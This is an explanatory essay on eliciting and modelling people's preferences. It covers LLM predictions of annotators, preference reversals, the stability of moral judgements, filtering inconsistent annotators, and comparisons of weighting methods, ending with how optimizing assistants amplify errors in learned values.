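If a language model could predict a person's answers, developers could ask that person far fewer questions. He and colleagues tested such predictions with their 32 annotators. They gave a language model up to eight of an annotator's judgements, sometimes with the spoken explanations, and asked it to predict 60 of that annotator's other judgements. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%.

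| What the language model received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person, average of four models | 45% | 50% |
| Judgements only, average | 49% | 50% |
| Judgements and explanations, average | 51% | 54% |
| Eight explained judgements, recommended model | 58% | 56% |

The models learned something about individuals, since their predictions were three to four percentage points more accurate when given examples from the annotator being predicted than when given examples from someone else. But on average, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that annotator's most common answer, such as "tie". When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models were right only 36–37% of the time, barely better than random guessing.

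The models were worse at predicting annotators who often disagreed with others and, for helpfulness, those who often called a tie. These are the people a developer most needs to ask, and replacing them with simulations could remove their disagreement from the data.

Collecting eight explained judgements takes about 45 minutes, enough time for the same person to make almost 50 ordinary ones. The explanations are therefore worth the time only if they help with many later predictions. He et al. also drew the examples from a pool of 40 so that they could balance the different answers, which would be harder with only eight.

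The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is far behind the models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. We also don't know how close 58% is to the highest achievable score, because the annotators, unlike Park and colleagues' participants, never answered the same questions twice. In a study by Jiang and colleagues (2025), which He and colleagues cite, language models struggled to infer individuals' preferences from statements about their values.

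Even imperfect predictions can save effort when the goal is an average. Suppose an airline wants to know how much its customers would pay for a faster flight. It can predict every customer's answer, ask 100 randomly chosen customers, and correct the average prediction by the average error among those 100. With a very large number of customers and a correlation of r between predictions and real answers, this is as precise as asking

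100 / (1 − r²)

people. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 answers worth 133, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them worth 110. The correction removes any general tendency to predict too high or too low, but can't tell the airline which customers it has misjudged.

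## Testing whether answers reflect stable preferences

Choosing questions well saves effort only if people have a preference to report. A traveller who has never thought about what an hour of their time is worth will still answer a question about it, and a computer can fit a value function to the answers. The traveller may have had the preference before the question or formed it while reading.

Many psychologists think people often build a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) called such values "labile", meaning that a change in wording or answer format can easily shift them. Payne, Bettman and Johnson describe an "adaptive decision maker" who changes strategy to suit the task, for example by ignoring features that the options share. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) applies the view that preferences are constructed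 to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, surgery or the environment.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets like these, which researchers offered to people in a Las Vegas casino. Each chip was worth 25 cents.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
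| Riskier | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

People chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, both of which win nine chips on average, and they picked each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. When two ways of asking what someone prefers give opposite answers like this, it is called a preference reversal.

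Such answers expose a person to a money pump like the one described earlier. If they price the riskier bet at $4 and the safer one at $2.50 but would rather play the safer one, an experimenter could sell them the riskier bet for $4, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $2.50.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had already found the pattern in three experiments. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit it. They drew up 13 objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, also made them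 less common by describing the bets as played 10 or 100 times.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked for the cause of preference reversals by adding a third option, a sure amount of money between a person's prices for the two bets. Someone who prices the riskier bet at $4 but would rather have $3 than the bet has overpriced it, judging by their own choices. Overpricing the riskier bet accounted for nearly two thirds of reversals, and preferences that formed a cycle for only about 10%. People probably overprice it because stating a price in dollars draws their attention to the dollar prize, which then acts as an anchor. With non-monetary prizes, such as a week of free films, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

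Preference reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambles. In one survey that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. A government could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two reasonable surveys.

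### The case for stable preferences with noise

The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but express them with random errors, as in the logit model. In a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, one person always refused a bet when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted it when the prize was 16 cents. Between those amounts, the person accepted more often as the prize grew.

Noise can even look like a systematic contradiction. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people who value a safer and a riskier bet equally but choose with some randomness. Offered a generous sure amount, each would still take the riskier bet 27% of the time and the safer one 7% of the time. The chance that someone prefers the riskier bet to the money, the money to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one is

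0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6%

The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 2.6%. A researcher who asked each question once could mistake this imbalance for a real cycle in people's preferences.

To avoid this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna asked 101 people the same questions repeatedly. One bet offered a 30% chance of £40 and the other a 70% chance of £15. People chose between each bet and nine sure amounts, from £4 to £12, four times each. The researchers estimated a bet's value from the number of times someone chose it:

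value = £3.50 + £0.25 × number of times chosen

Someone who chose a bet in 16 of the 36 questions therefore valued it at £7.50. These values contradicted people's direct choices between the bets in only 10 of 101 cases. But when the researchers asked people directly for their values, under rules that rewarded honest answers, the usual reversals returned strongly.

Each side is partly right, because people's choices were mostly consistent once the researchers allowed for noise, but choosing and pricing produced different preferences. Researchers can detect noise by repeating a question, but to find out whether the answer depends on the method, they have to ask in a different way.

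### The same kidney choices over two weeks

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

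Stability here means the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a pair. Across the two studies, people gave a different answer about 10–18% of the time in controversial cases, although the averages for individual cases range only from 10% to 14%. In the second study's uncontroversial cases, they did so 1% of the time or less. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

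Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In one controversial case, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less common answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. Counting only answers that took at least nine seconds lowered average stability only from 93% to 92%.

Difficulty was a better explanation for the changed answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and used it to score the patients. In controversial cases, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close, as a model of stable preferences with noise predicts. Researchers need close cases to estimate a person's trade-offs precisely, so they can't just leave them out.

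Some people may also have changed how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and used the models to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. Sampling error explains part of the disagreement, since models of simulated people who each followed one fixed rule matched 89% of the time. The lower figure for real people suggests that some of them changed their decision rules between sessions.

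*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed 6–20% of their answers, depending on the case. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they were working out what mattered to them or, perhaps, because they were getting tired. Choices alone can't show which, so a developer can't tell from them whether to trust the early sessions or the late ones.

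### The highest hit rate a model can reach

People's inconsistency limits how often a model can predict their choices correctly, as with the traveller who picks flight A only 73% of the time. The kidney data imply a ceiling of about 86–88% for the second study's controversial cases and at least 99% for the uncontroversial ones. An equal mix of the two would have a ceiling of about 93%.

These figures are slightly too high because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same data. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would appear to be 59% stable on average, though nobody could expect to predict more than half of the tosses.

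A developer can estimate the ceiling by asking each question twice. If a share r of the answers match, reversing the earlier calculation for test–retest reliability gives

ceiling = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If 77% of answers match, the ceiling is about 87%. This assumes the two answers are independent and all questions are equally hard. If difficulty varies, the true ceiling is lower.

Models of individuals predicted 91% of choices in Boerstler and colleagues' first study and 89% in the second. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, got similar results, 89–92%, from the same kidney survey. Most of the pairs in these tests appeared only once, so nobody knows exactly how accurate a model could be, but some of the remaining errors probably reflect people's inconsistency. Repeating some questions would help a developer whose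 model is 89% accurate judge whether a more complex one is worth paying for.

The ceiling on predictive accuracy also differs between people. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

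### When an annotator has no preference

Another possibility is that an annotator rating AI outputs has no preference at all. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of answer, with examples from PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations described earlier. Each pair of scores comes from one annotator rating the same reply on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested response |
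|---|---|---|
| No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault of the instrument | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
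| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it, and preserve disagreement between people |

The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a constructed preference, four a fault of the instrument and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers. The labels are also debatable. For example, an annotator might always find a greeting adequate but not know whether "adequate" means 50 or 100, in which case the inconsistency comes from the scale.

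To measure inconsistency more widely, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs from the PRISM dataset, although a robustness check in the same paper gives 55% at the same similarity threshold.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. In this dataset, 36% of ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of these comparisons, Ghafouri and colleagues thought the prompts did differ in harmfulness, so some of the differences in ratings were correct.

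The three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent provide better evidence. About 17% of people's ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two ways of asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. Even for these pairs, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one version said "without exploiting them", which could reasonably affect a harm rating.

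### What the 18.6% figure means

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this test, they did not measure inconsistency with repeated questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of their ratings

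A person whose ratings vary as much within themes as across them has a ratio of about 1. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose Ann rates five prompts about weapons 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as they become more dangerous, while Ben rates them all 100. The variance of Ann's ratings is 800 and Ben's is zero. If the variance within random groups is 1,000 for both, Ann's ratio is 0.8 and Ben's is 0. Ann would count as less consistent than Ben even if she gave exactly the same ratings when asked again.

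This could help explain why annotators with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. People who rate every prompt in a dangerous theme near 100 have little variance in their ratings for that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure seems to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half reversed only 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would also reverse some close verdicts, so the effect of inconsistency itself could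 be even smaller.

### Who would be filtered out

Filtering out people whose answers change might discard those who think hardest. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when people weighed more features, considered the case harder or took longer. Among the people whose answers changed most, 55 used much the same decision rule in every session and relied on many features. Another 153 changed their rules more and answered faster. The second group may include more careless people, but a simple cut-off for stability would remove both groups.

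Repeating easy questions is a fairer test than repeating hard ones, because a thoughtful person may hesitate between two similar patients but should rarely change their mind when one patient is better in almost every way. Someone who often contradicts themselves on easy questions is probably not paying attention or doesn't understand the task.

An annotator can hold a minority view consistently. Li and colleagues found that annotators' education and experience of toxic content help explain why they disagree about harm. If someone consistently rates a prompt as harmless while most people call it harmful, a test based on repeated questions would keep their answers, but a filter based on agreement with the majority would remove them.

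Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted scores on their inconsistency measure, so the filter is less likely to exclude a particular social group. But it would still exclude more of the people who gave low harm scores. Before removing anyone, a developer should compare the average answers of the people the filter would keep with those of the people it would remove. If the averages differ, filtering changes whose standards the data reflect as well as how noisy the data are.

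The benefits of filtering are also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. When Sheraz and colleagues added a measure of stability to models that pooled everyone's kidney choices, accuracy rose slightly in some tests and fell in others. Giving inconsistent answers less weight is safer than deleting them, because someone who picks A over B 70% of the time still shows a weak preference.

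### A practical test plan

Suppose an airline wants to collect 10,000 choices between flights, at a cost of 50 cents per choice. It could include five checks, in quantities based on Ghafouri and colleagues' advice.

1. Repeat 5–8% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. At 5%, this adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Each person should see 15–20 repeats. With 20, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is enough to spot random answers but not to rank reliable people.
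2. Reverse the order of the flights in some of the repeats, and shuffle the attributes.
3. Reword 10–15% of the questions without changing the facts. For example, "25 hours or 35 hours" could become "35 hours or 25 hours, which is ten hours less". Showing both versions to the same people in separate sessions gives the clearest comparison.
4. Offer "no opinion" as well as "equally good". A traveller who has compared two flights and doesn't mind which they get has a preference that a model can use, while someone who can't judge them does not.
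5. Ask 10–20 people what they took the question to mean. "Comfort" could mean a wide seat to one person and a short layover to another. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

The right response depends on which check fails.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Repeats differ mainly on close choices | Model the noise, and collect more answers if the decision depends on these choices |
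| Repeats differ even on easy choices | Check the instructions, then stop using that person's answers if the problem continues |
| Reversing the order changes answers | Collect equal numbers in each order and model the effect |
| Rewording changes the average answer | Reword to make the facts clearer, and report both results if the gap remains |
| Many people choose "no opinion" | Stop, or give them relevant information before asking again |
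| People interpret the question differently | Reword it or split it into separate questions |
| Answers drift in one direction over time | Collect reasons and ask people which answers they stand by |

More data helps with only some of these problems. If someone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it 95% of the time. But if one wording raises the average harm score by 15 points, recruiting more annotators will only make the estimate of that effect more precise.

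When people have no settled preference, researchers can help them form one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argue that designers of environmental surveys should act as architects helping to build a value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. They recommend breaking the decision into attributes and working through the trade-offs, as in the value models described earlier. An airline could show a traveller that their choices value their time at $20 an hour but their stated price values it at $40, and ask which figure they stand by. If the traveller still can't say, the airline should stop asking and offer both flights.

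## Comparing the accuracy of the methods

Even people with settled preferences can give different weights when an analyst asks in different ways. To find out which weights are right, researchers have checked how well each method predicts the same people's other choices, as Ellis and Huang did with written instructions and past choices. Researchers have also taught people a value function and checked which method recovers it.

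### Five ways to weigh a college applicant

In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982), 70 people judged imaginary college applicants who differed in verbal and quantitative test scores, high-school grades and extracurricular activities. The researchers determined each person's weights for these attributes in five ways: regression on ratings of 10 or 15 applicants, trade-offs, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, dividing 100 points, and giving every attribute equal weight. Each person also compared 20 pairs of applicants, with money as an incentive to take care.

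The methods produced systematically different weights. Four of them predicted the comparisons about equally well, and equal weighting was clearly worse. People trusted a method less when they found it harder. Since the four were similarly accurate, an analyst could reasonably have chosen whichever of them people found easiest.

Participants also chose one of five curve shapes for each attribute, which let them show, for example, that an extra point matters less when a score is already high. Models with these curves predicted worse than models with straight lines. A curve can improve a model only if people describe it accurately enough, and choosing from five shapes is a rough way to describe it.

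### When equal weights are good enough

Dawes (1979) viewed equal weights much more favourably in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. One of his examples used three facts about 111 psychology graduate students (entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and how selective their college was) to predict how their professors later rated them.

| Prediction | Correlation with professors' later ratings |
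|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.48 |
| Weights fitted to half the students and tested on the rest | 0.38 |
| The admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its margin of error is about 0.4. More surprisingly, equal weights beat fitted ones. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and can need 15 or 20 cases per attribute before they predict new cases better than equal weights.

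Schoemaker and Waid had at most 15 ratings for four attributes, yet their fitted weights won. The difference is probably in what the researchers were predicting. Test scores and grades explain little of a student's later success, whereas a person's ratings of applicants depend mostly on the attributes in front of them. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the typical error in a fitted weight is

√[(1 − R²) / (cases − attributes − 1)]

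where R² is the share of variation that the attributes explain. Suppose R² is 0.2 for students' success and 0.9 for one person's ratings. With 55 students and three attributes, the error is about half the size of an average weight. With 15 ratings and four attributes, it is only about a fifth.

Equal weights also do better when the true weights are similar. For uncorrelated attributes that vary equally, the correlation between equal weights and the true value function is

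sum of true weights / √(number of attributes × sum of squared weights)

For four uncorrelated, standardized attributes, the correlation between an equally weighted sum and a weighted sum is 0.91 for weights of 4:3:2:1 and 0.81 for 8:4:2:1. Equal weighting still requires knowing whether more of each attribute is better or worse. To predict how happy couples were, Dawes subtracted how often they argued from how often they made love, because arguing more suggests a less happy couple.

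Equal weights are a sensible starting point when data are scarce and the goal is to predict an outcome such as success in a course. They are less useful for learning what a particular person values, because using them means assuming that every attribute matters equally to that person. An equal-weight model would make the same predictions for a traveller who cares only about price as for one who cares only about time.

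Dawes also describes studies in which a model of a judge predicted outcomes better than the judge did. In one, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. Researchers fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions, and every model was more accurate than the judge it was based on, probably because it applied the judge's weights without the judge's random errors. A fitted value function could similarly describe a traveller's preferences better than any one of their choices, though it would not account for good reasons to make an exception.

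### Does combining methods help?

Marketing researchers have compared methods by how well they predict which product people choose. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber, Wittink and colleagues, 1993) reports a large national study that collected ratings of separate attributes, comparisons of pairs of products, and judgements of complete products. Models that combined several of these kinds of information consistently predicted choices better than models based on one, and the most accurate model used all three.

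One explanation is that each kind of question captures a different part of how people choose. Practice may also help, since judgements of complete products were significantly more accurate when people made them after the other tasks. An analyst might therefore get some of the benefit by asking warm-up questions.

Other studies found no gain from combining methods. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) cites Srinivasan and Park (1997), who collected self-explicated ratings of attributes and their levels, then added judgements of products that varied only in the attributes each person considered most important. The ratings alone predicted choices slightly better than the ratings and judgements together, though the difference was not statistically significant.

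Netzer and Srinivasan found much the same with digital cameras that differed in 12 attributes. They tested two methods in which people first give self-explicated ratings and then compare 21 pairs of partly described cameras. Adaptive conjoint analysis selects pairs that the person should find about equally good, while the polyhedral method selects pairs to quickly narrow the range of possible weights. Neither method predicted choices better than the ratings alone.

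### Comparing attributes two at a time

Netzer and Srinivasan designed an adaptive version of self-explicated ratings that stops people from calling every attribute important, without asking them to divide 100 points among 12 attributes at once.

1. People rate how much they like each level of each attribute.
2. They rank the attributes by how much they would value going from the worst level to the best.
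3. They divide 100 points between two attributes at a time. A split of 75 and 25 means that one attribute matters three times as much as the other.
4. A computer chooses the next pairs and estimates the weights by regression.

The computer starts with the attributes at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. It estimates the others by drawing straight lines between these three, then asks about the gap where the estimates could be most wrong. The largest possible total error in a gap is

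(weight at the top − weight at the bottom) × number of attributes between them / 2

For one participant, the first three weights were 21.4 for resolution, 8.5 for battery life and 0.7 for video. Four attributes lay between resolution and battery life, giving a possible error of 26, and five lay between battery life and video, giving a possible error of 19. The first gap had the larger possible error, so the computer next asked about price, which was in the middle of that gap. Participants answered about 18 such questions on average, instead of the 66 needed to cover every pair.

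To test the methods, the researchers had 151 people rank two sets of four cameras.

| Method | Predicted the favourite of four | Predicted the better of two | Average interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive self-explication | 61% | 72% | 906 seconds |
| Self-explicated ratings | 45% | 67% | First part of the two interviews below |
| Polyhedral method | 44% | 66% | 1,296 seconds |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 64% | 867 seconds |
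| Guessing | 25% | 50% | None |

The polyhedral interview was long partly because the software paused for six to eight seconds between questions. The adaptive interview would have taken only about 760 seconds if it had stopped after the first seven point-splitting questions, which predicted favourites as well as the full set did.

Ranking the attributes accounted for around half of the improvement. With the ranking and only one point-splitting question, the hit rate was 52%. The adaptive method also produced a wider spread of weights than the others, but this wasn't its only advantage, because the other methods still predicted significantly worse when the researchers stretched their weights to whatever spread gave the best predictions.

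Changing the questions affected accuracy more than changing the statistical method. Pooling information across people, as in the hierarchical Bayesian method described earlier, raised the hit rates for favourite cameras by only one to four percentage points.

Adaptive self-explication had a smaller advantage in a second experiment, with 189 people and laptops that differed in 14 attributes. It predicted 54% of favourites, compared with 46% for both adaptive conjoint analysis and a fixed set of point-splitting questions without the ranking. With pooling across people, its lead over adaptive conjoint analysis shrank to 55% against 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

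These results are promising for a method that takes about 15 minutes and can handle many attributes. But the researchers were testing their own method, most participants were students, and nobody had to buy the camera or laptop they ranked highest. The researchers also didn't repeat the test choices, so we don't know how close 61% is to the best achievable score.

### Recovering prices that people had learned

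Predicting choices doesn't show whether the weights themselves are right. For that, researchers need people whose value function they already know. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, created such people by teaching students to price diamonds. Nine students saw 100 diamonds, each with scores from 0 to 10 for carat (weight), cut, clarity and colour. They guessed each price, and a computer then showed them the correct one, calculated as

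price = 400 × carat + 200 × cut + 100 × clarity + 50 × colour + 500 + random error

The true weights were in the ratio 8:4:2:1, but nobody told the students this. Afterwards they ranked the attributes and said how many times more important one was than another. The researchers also estimated weights by regression on the students' price guesses. They then priced the diamonds with each set of weights and compared the results with prices based on the true weights.

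| Source of weights | Typical correlation with the taught values |
|---|---|
| Regression on price guesses | 0.97 |
| Direct ratings of importance | 0.94 |
| Ranking the attributes | 0.94 |
| Carat alone | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 |

For three students, direct ratings and rankings were less accurate than regression. All three ranked cut first, although their guesses showed that they had learned to rely on carat. They may have been reporting what they already believed about real diamonds.

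According to John and von Winterfeldt, direct ratings of importance were as accurate as pricing out and trade-offs in a later experiment with the same 8:4:2:1 weights. This is compatible with the evidence that people ignore attributes' ranges when they rate importance directly. In the 1978 experiment, every attribute ran from 0 to 10, and the students had seen 100 examples before they rated anything, so they had no chance to make the mistake of failing to adjust their ratings when an analyst changes a range.

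A high correlation can also hide inaccurate weights. Suppose a student ranks the attributes correctly and an analyst turns the ranking into weights of 4:3:2:1. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the resulting prices have a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, even though the weights make carat only four times as important as colour when it is really eight times.

### Recovering how attributes combine

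John and von Winterfeldt tested whether analysts could also discover the form of a value function. They taught 20 students to price diamonds from size and quality, eight with an additive rule and 12 with a multiplicative one. Two analysts, an expert and a graduate student, then interviewed the students without knowing which rule each had learned.

The analysts asked, among other things, what a large diamond of the worst quality and a tiny diamond of the best quality would be worth. From the answers, they correctly identified whether size and quality were complements or substitutes for 10 of the 12 students who had learned a multiplicative rule. They identified only two of the eight additive rules, but the test for these was very strict. If a student valued the two diamonds at $4,900 and $5,000 and the best diamond at $10,000, the $100 difference between the sum and $10,000 would count as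 an interaction. The expert did no better overall than the graduate student.

With four attributes and ten students, the analysts again detected all four cases of complements, but they recovered the weights poorly. Two students had learned a rule in which the largest weight was four times the smallest. Their estimates of diamonds' values implied ratios of 17 and 10. Their answers about gambles implied more accurate ratios, 3 and 4, but the wrong order for the four attributes.

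John and von Winterfeldt suggest adding one question to the usual ratings of importance: what is a diamond worth if it is halfway up every scale? If the answer is half the value of the best diamond, an additive rule may be adequate. For two equally important attributes, the weight of each is

w = 2 × (value of the middle diamond / value of the best) − 0.5

In the earlier example, the middle diamond was worth $4,500 and the best $10,000, which gives the correct weight of 0.4. The question is easy to ask, but people don't always answer it consistently. Six of the 20 students gave a value that no multiplicative rule could combine with their importance ratings.

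### Do taught values resemble real ones?

John and von Winterfeldt argue that people learn many of their real values too, from instructions at work or from seeing how their decisions turn out. A loan officer who has learned which borrowers repay is like a student who has learned to price diamonds. The comparison doesn't fit someone choosing between a job near their parents and a better-paid one abroad, because nobody has shown them 100 such jobs and the correct value of each.

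The students also had less reason to change their minds because they knew that a right answer existed, whereas people asked to value an unfamiliar wetland may be forming their values as they answer. Diamond experiments therefore test whether people can report values they already have. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better with vaguer preferences, but one that passes may still fail with them.

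Tests with simulated people, such as Metz and colleagues' comparison of feedback types, are even further from real preferences than the diamond study. That study used real students, who misunderstood questions, rounded their numbers and brought their own beliefs about diamonds.

### Why the wrong weights can look right

Return to the traveller whose weights are 0.6 for price and 0.4 for time, and suppose an analyst accidentally swaps them. The model now values an hour at $45 instead of $20. How often this leads to a wrong prediction depends on which flights the analyst uses to test it. If price and time scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the true and swapped value functions is

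(0.48 + 0.52r) / (0.52 + 0.48r)

The last column below assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Flights in the test | r | Correlation between value functions | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flights tend to be fast | 0.5 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Price and time are unrelated | 0 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Cheap flights tend to be slow | −0.8 | 0.47 | 66% |
| Cheap flights are nearly always slow | −0.9 | 0.14 | 54% |

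The weights matter least when flights that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, so a test on such flights reveals little about the weights. In a second experiment by John and Edwards, equal weights had a correlation of 0.74 with the taught prices when two attributes tended to rise together. The correlation was only 0.28 with a different set of prices and attributes that strongly tended to move in opposite directions.

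This could help explain why different methods often seem equally accurate. Schoemaker and Waid's result means that the differences between their weights rarely mattered for the applicants in the test, not that the weights were interchangeable for every decision.

A model with the wrong form can also seem accurate. In one of the rules that John and von Winterfeldt taught, size and quality are such strong complements that a diamond with the best score on one and the worst on the other is worth only $909, while the best diamond is worth $10,000. An additive model with equal weights leaves out this interaction, but it still has a correlation of 0.95 with the true values across diamonds with random, unrelated scores.

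| Diamond | Additive model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect quality, a tenth of the way up the size scale | $5,500 | $1,818 |
| Halfway up both scales | $5,000 | $2,955 |

The additive model picks the wrong one. In the experiment itself, additive models based on students' importance ratings had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the multiplicative rules, but their largest errors averaged about half the price range.

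### When an AI system searches for the best option

An assistant that only ranks a random list of flights could do well with the swapped weights. An assistant that searches thousands of routes for the best flight would do much worse, because the search discards the easy cases and leaves the flights on which the two sets of weights disagree.

Suppose that the cheapest flight takes 40 hours and costs $400, and that the lowest fare for saving s hours is

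fare = 400 + 1.5 × s²

Each further hour costs more to save, so the assistant should keep saving time until the next hour costs as much as it is worth. If the assistant values the traveller's time at $20 an hour, it saves 6.7 hours and pays $467, which is $67 better than the 40-hour flight by the traveller's own values. If it uses $45 an hour, it saves 15 hours and pays $737.50. The extra $337.50 buys time worth only $300 to the traveller, so the assistant would have done better to buy the cheapest ticket without searching.

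A search can also find options unlike any that people judged. Suppose the traveller would pay $20 to avoid each hour of a journey up to 40 hours, and $60 to avoid each hour beyond that because it means a second night without a bed. A model fitted to journeys of 20 to 40 hours could predict every choice in that range and still rank a 50-hour flight for $150 above a 40-hour flight for $400. The longer flight saves $250, and the model would count the extra ten hours as a loss of $200, but the traveller would pay $600 to avoid them.

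The same problem may help explain why learned rewards that closely tracked the true ones sometimes still produced poor agents in Metz and colleagues' simulations. John and von Winterfeldt had pointed out decades earlier that a correlation across all options matters to someone who needs a complete ranking, but most decisions require only the best option.

Developers can test for this by asking people to compare the options the system selects with strong alternatives it rejected. For the travel assistant, that means comparing the $737.50 flight with the $467 one, rather than two flights drawn at random. They should also measure how much the traveller loses when the system is wrong, because a hit rate counts choosing a flight that is $1 worse the same as choosing one that is $100 worse.
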